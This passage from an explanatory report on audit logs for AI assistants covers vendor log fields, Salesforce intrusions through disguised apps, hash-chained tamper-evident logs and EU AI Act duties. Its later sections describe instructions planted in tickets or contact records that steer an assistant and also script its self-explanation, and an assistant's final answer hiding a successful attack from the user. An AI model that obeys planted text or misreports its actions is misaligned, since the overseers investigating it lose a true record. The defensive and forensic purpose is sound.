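Microsoft's Purview audit service comes closest to the full record. Its records of interactions with AI applications have fields for the agent and its version, the model, the files and messages the agent opened, the policy that blocked access to any of them, and whether Microsoft detected planted instructions in a particular item. Microsoft includes this for its own Copilots. For other vendors' assistants, the company using them has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing, and Purview then keeps the entries for 180 days. Microsoft lists no field for a person's approval or for how to undo a change.

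Google's *Gmail Activity Events* includes an event for an application opening a message on a user's behalf, and since September 2025 Google has also logged one when its Gemini assistant does so (Google, 2025). The Gmail log has fields for an agent's name and identifier, but Google leaves them out of delivery events, so Duarte would have to match message identifiers to trace the assistant's reply. Google also warns that administrators can search only for messages that haven't been deleted from the trash. Google's *OAuth log events* records each approval of an outside application, so a grant like the one at Vercel would appear there. Google's *Calendar audit log* records whether a change came through the web page or the programming interface, along with the address.

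Salesforce charges for most of the logs needed to trace what an assistant did. Customers of its main business editions get free files only on logins, logouts, total API use and a few other events. Each file becomes available after 24 hours and is kept for one day, so companies that want to keep the files must download them daily. If Cloudflare had kept its logs for only one day, it would have lost the record of the Drift attack before it learned of the theft.

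Salesforce's *Using Event Monitoring* gives one year as the default retention for log files under the paid subscription. Salesforce's *ApiEvent* describes a separate paid record of queries, which covers reads through the API but not calls from the mobile app. An earlier edition of the guide warned that Salesforce did not treat the log files as a durable system of record, so a company that may need to prove something a year later has reason to copy them elsewhere.

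### A year of Salesforce intrusions

On 13 July, Microsoft (2026) published a study of attacks on Salesforce customers between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The attackers' methods resembled those of the extortion group ShinyHunters, and Microsoft saw the activity in retail, education, manufacturing and other industries.

In some cases the attackers phoned employees, pretended to be IT support, and talked them through approving an application disguised as Data Loader, a Salesforce tool, which then read customer records with the employee's rights. In other cases they used tokens from compromised vendors, as with Drift, Klue and Gainsight. The Hacker News (2026) describes a third route, in which customers had given anonymous visitors to their Salesforce sites too much access, and attackers went through the results page by page to get past a limit of 2,000 records.

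Sign-in monitoring detected very little of this because it checks for wrong passwords, strange locations and missing codes, and an approved application produces none of them. Microsoft concluded that the activity often looked the same as legitimate use because it ran through trusted identities and authorised integrations.

The tools that followed monitor what an application does after it has access. Microsoft worked with Salesforce to obtain more detailed events and attach each one to a named application and its scopes. Microsoft Defender can now raise an alert when an application connects from a new address, or when it accesses a type of record or calls a part of the interface for the first time. It also gives every connected application a risk score from 0 to 100 and lists those unused for 90 days.

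The new detections require Salesforce's paid event monitoring, and Microsoft sells Defender. The study includes no figures for how many intrusions the alerts catch or how many false alarms they raise. The list of unused applications would also have come too late for Zscaler, whose abandoned Drift connection had been idle for well under 90 days. Microsoft had to withdraw two network addresses it had published as signs of the attackers, because they belonged to a researcher.

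Behavioural alerts should work better for the example company's assistant than for most integrations because its work is regular. It looks up about 100 contacts a day, one at a time. At that pace, a thief would need 500 days to copy all 50,000 records. If Duarte sets an alert at 300 lookups a day, a thief could copy about 200 records a day alongside the assistant's normal work without triggering it, and would need 250 days. An assistant allowed to run bulk reports for the sales team would have no steady pattern, so a thief's large export would look like a legitimate one.

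The company can also check the CRM against its own record, which needs no statistics. Every CRM entry under `email-assistant` should match a line the gateway wrote. An entry without a match means somebody has used the credential elsewhere.

### Keeping the log honest

All this assumes that nobody has altered the log. Oswal and Cadeddu object that in conventional logging, the party whose behaviour the log is supposed to evidence also writes, stores and displays it. They consider such a log adequate for finding bugs but not for a dispute. The objection applies to a vendor that runs the assistant and also keeps the only record of what it did.

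The minimum is that the assistant's identity can add entries but cannot change or delete them. A hash chain goes further by making alterations visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a different one. Each entry r gets a fingerprint that also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

The sign ‖ means the two texts are joined. If someone later changes the third entry, h₃ no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it.

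Whoever controls the log can change an entry, recalculate everything after it in seconds and present a chain with no visible fault. Deleting the most recent entries is even easier, because the rest of the chain is still consistent. The chain is useful only if somebody else holds a recent fingerprint.

In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe, a key service signs each entry with a key that never leaves the service. The customer can export the records and check them with a separate program, without using the vendor's systems. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could still alter past records and sign them again. A customer with an earlier export could show that this had happened but could not have prevented it.

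They report two mistakes from building the system that are more instructive than the design. An export can contain only genuine entries and still omit some, so it has to state which period it covers and whether that period is complete. Their software once got the completeness field wrong, and they now have it enter "false" whenever it cannot determine completeness. The second mistake was that a program meant to verify the chain checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready, because it treated the absence of errors as success. Duarte can guard against that by altering one entry in a copy of the log every month and confirming that the verifier rejects it.

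Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds this software. It runs in a small number of private pilots, and they claim no measured outcomes. They acknowledge that if the control service fails, every agent it governs stops. They also acknowledge that if the system signs entries slightly after the action to avoid delays, someone could briefly change an entry unnoticed. They say simpler controls are enough when an agent's possible actions are few and known in advance and no outsider will ever need proof of what the agent did.

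The example company meets only part of that description. Its assistant has a short list of tasks, but customers may dispute what it did. A cheap arrangement would suit it, in which the gateway calculates the chain and each evening emails the latest fingerprint to the company's outside accountant, who has no access to the log and no stake in the assistant. If someone later changed a previous day's entries, the log would no longer match the fingerprint in the accountant's mailbox. Someone could still alter an entry on the day it was written, before the email goes out.

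A hash chain protects log entries only after the gateway has written them, so it does not catch entries that were false when written. The email, ticketing, CRM and calendar systems' own logs are therefore worth keeping as a second source, since the assistant's vendor does not control them.

The record lists `nora.pell` as having approved the new time, but this relies on the gateway having reported her approval correctly. If her phone signs the approval with a key stored on it, together with the exact slot and text she saw, the company has something close to non-repudiation. The signature would prove that the approval came from her phone, though not that she had read the change.

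### Causes, stated reasons and personal data

A log shows which actions the assistant took and in what order, but what caused each action has to be inferred. For example, message 7731 started a task, but the model also read a ticket and a contact record, and either could have contained planted text. Logging everything the model read at least narrows the search for the cause.

An investigator might rerun the task with and without the suspect text. Because the model may respond differently to the same input, twenty runs of each version would give better evidence than one. If the assistant moved the visit in 19 runs with the text and in none without it, the text was very probably the cause. The test also needs the same model version, which is why the record includes it, but the vendor may have withdrawn that version by then.

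Asking the assistant why it acted is easier than logging the message that triggered the action, but much less reliable. The model writes its explanation after reading the material that may have misled it, and an instruction planted in that material can also tell it what explanation to give. The Gray Swan competition showed that an assistant's final answer can hide a successful attack from the user. A company can store the model's explanation as a lead for investigators, labelled as model output, but should not use it to fill in the policy decision or the trigger in the log.

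Detailed logs also create a second collection of personal data. The Exchange entry in Graeber's exercise contains the recipient's address and the subject line, as does Gmail's log. Subject lines from customers may mention illness, debts or when a house will be empty. In the EU, data protection law covers these entries as well as the mailbox. The example company can limit the exposure by storing message and contact IDs instead of text, and by restricting who may read the log.

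A message number is of little use once someone deletes the message, so the company could also store a fingerprint of the message text. If the customer later produces her own copy of an email, the company can use the fingerprint to check whether it matches the one the assistant read, without keeping any of the text in the log.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires automatic event logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers and the companies that use such systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties have not yet taken effect, and an assistant that answers support mail and reschedules boiler visits would normally fall outside them.

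A change of purpose could bring the assistant into the high-risk category, which includes systems that allocate work according to a person's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate staff performance. The company would need legal advice if it let the assistant assign visits according to how each technician had performed. Purview's 180-day log retention for other vendors' applications would then fall slightly short of six months.

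The Act's transparency rules, which Otsuka and colleagues date to August 2026, concern telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and do not require a log. Otsuka and colleagues also note that the Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. If the customer with the missed visit claims compensation, the company and its vendor would have to rely on their contract, general liability law and whatever records they have kept to settle who pays.
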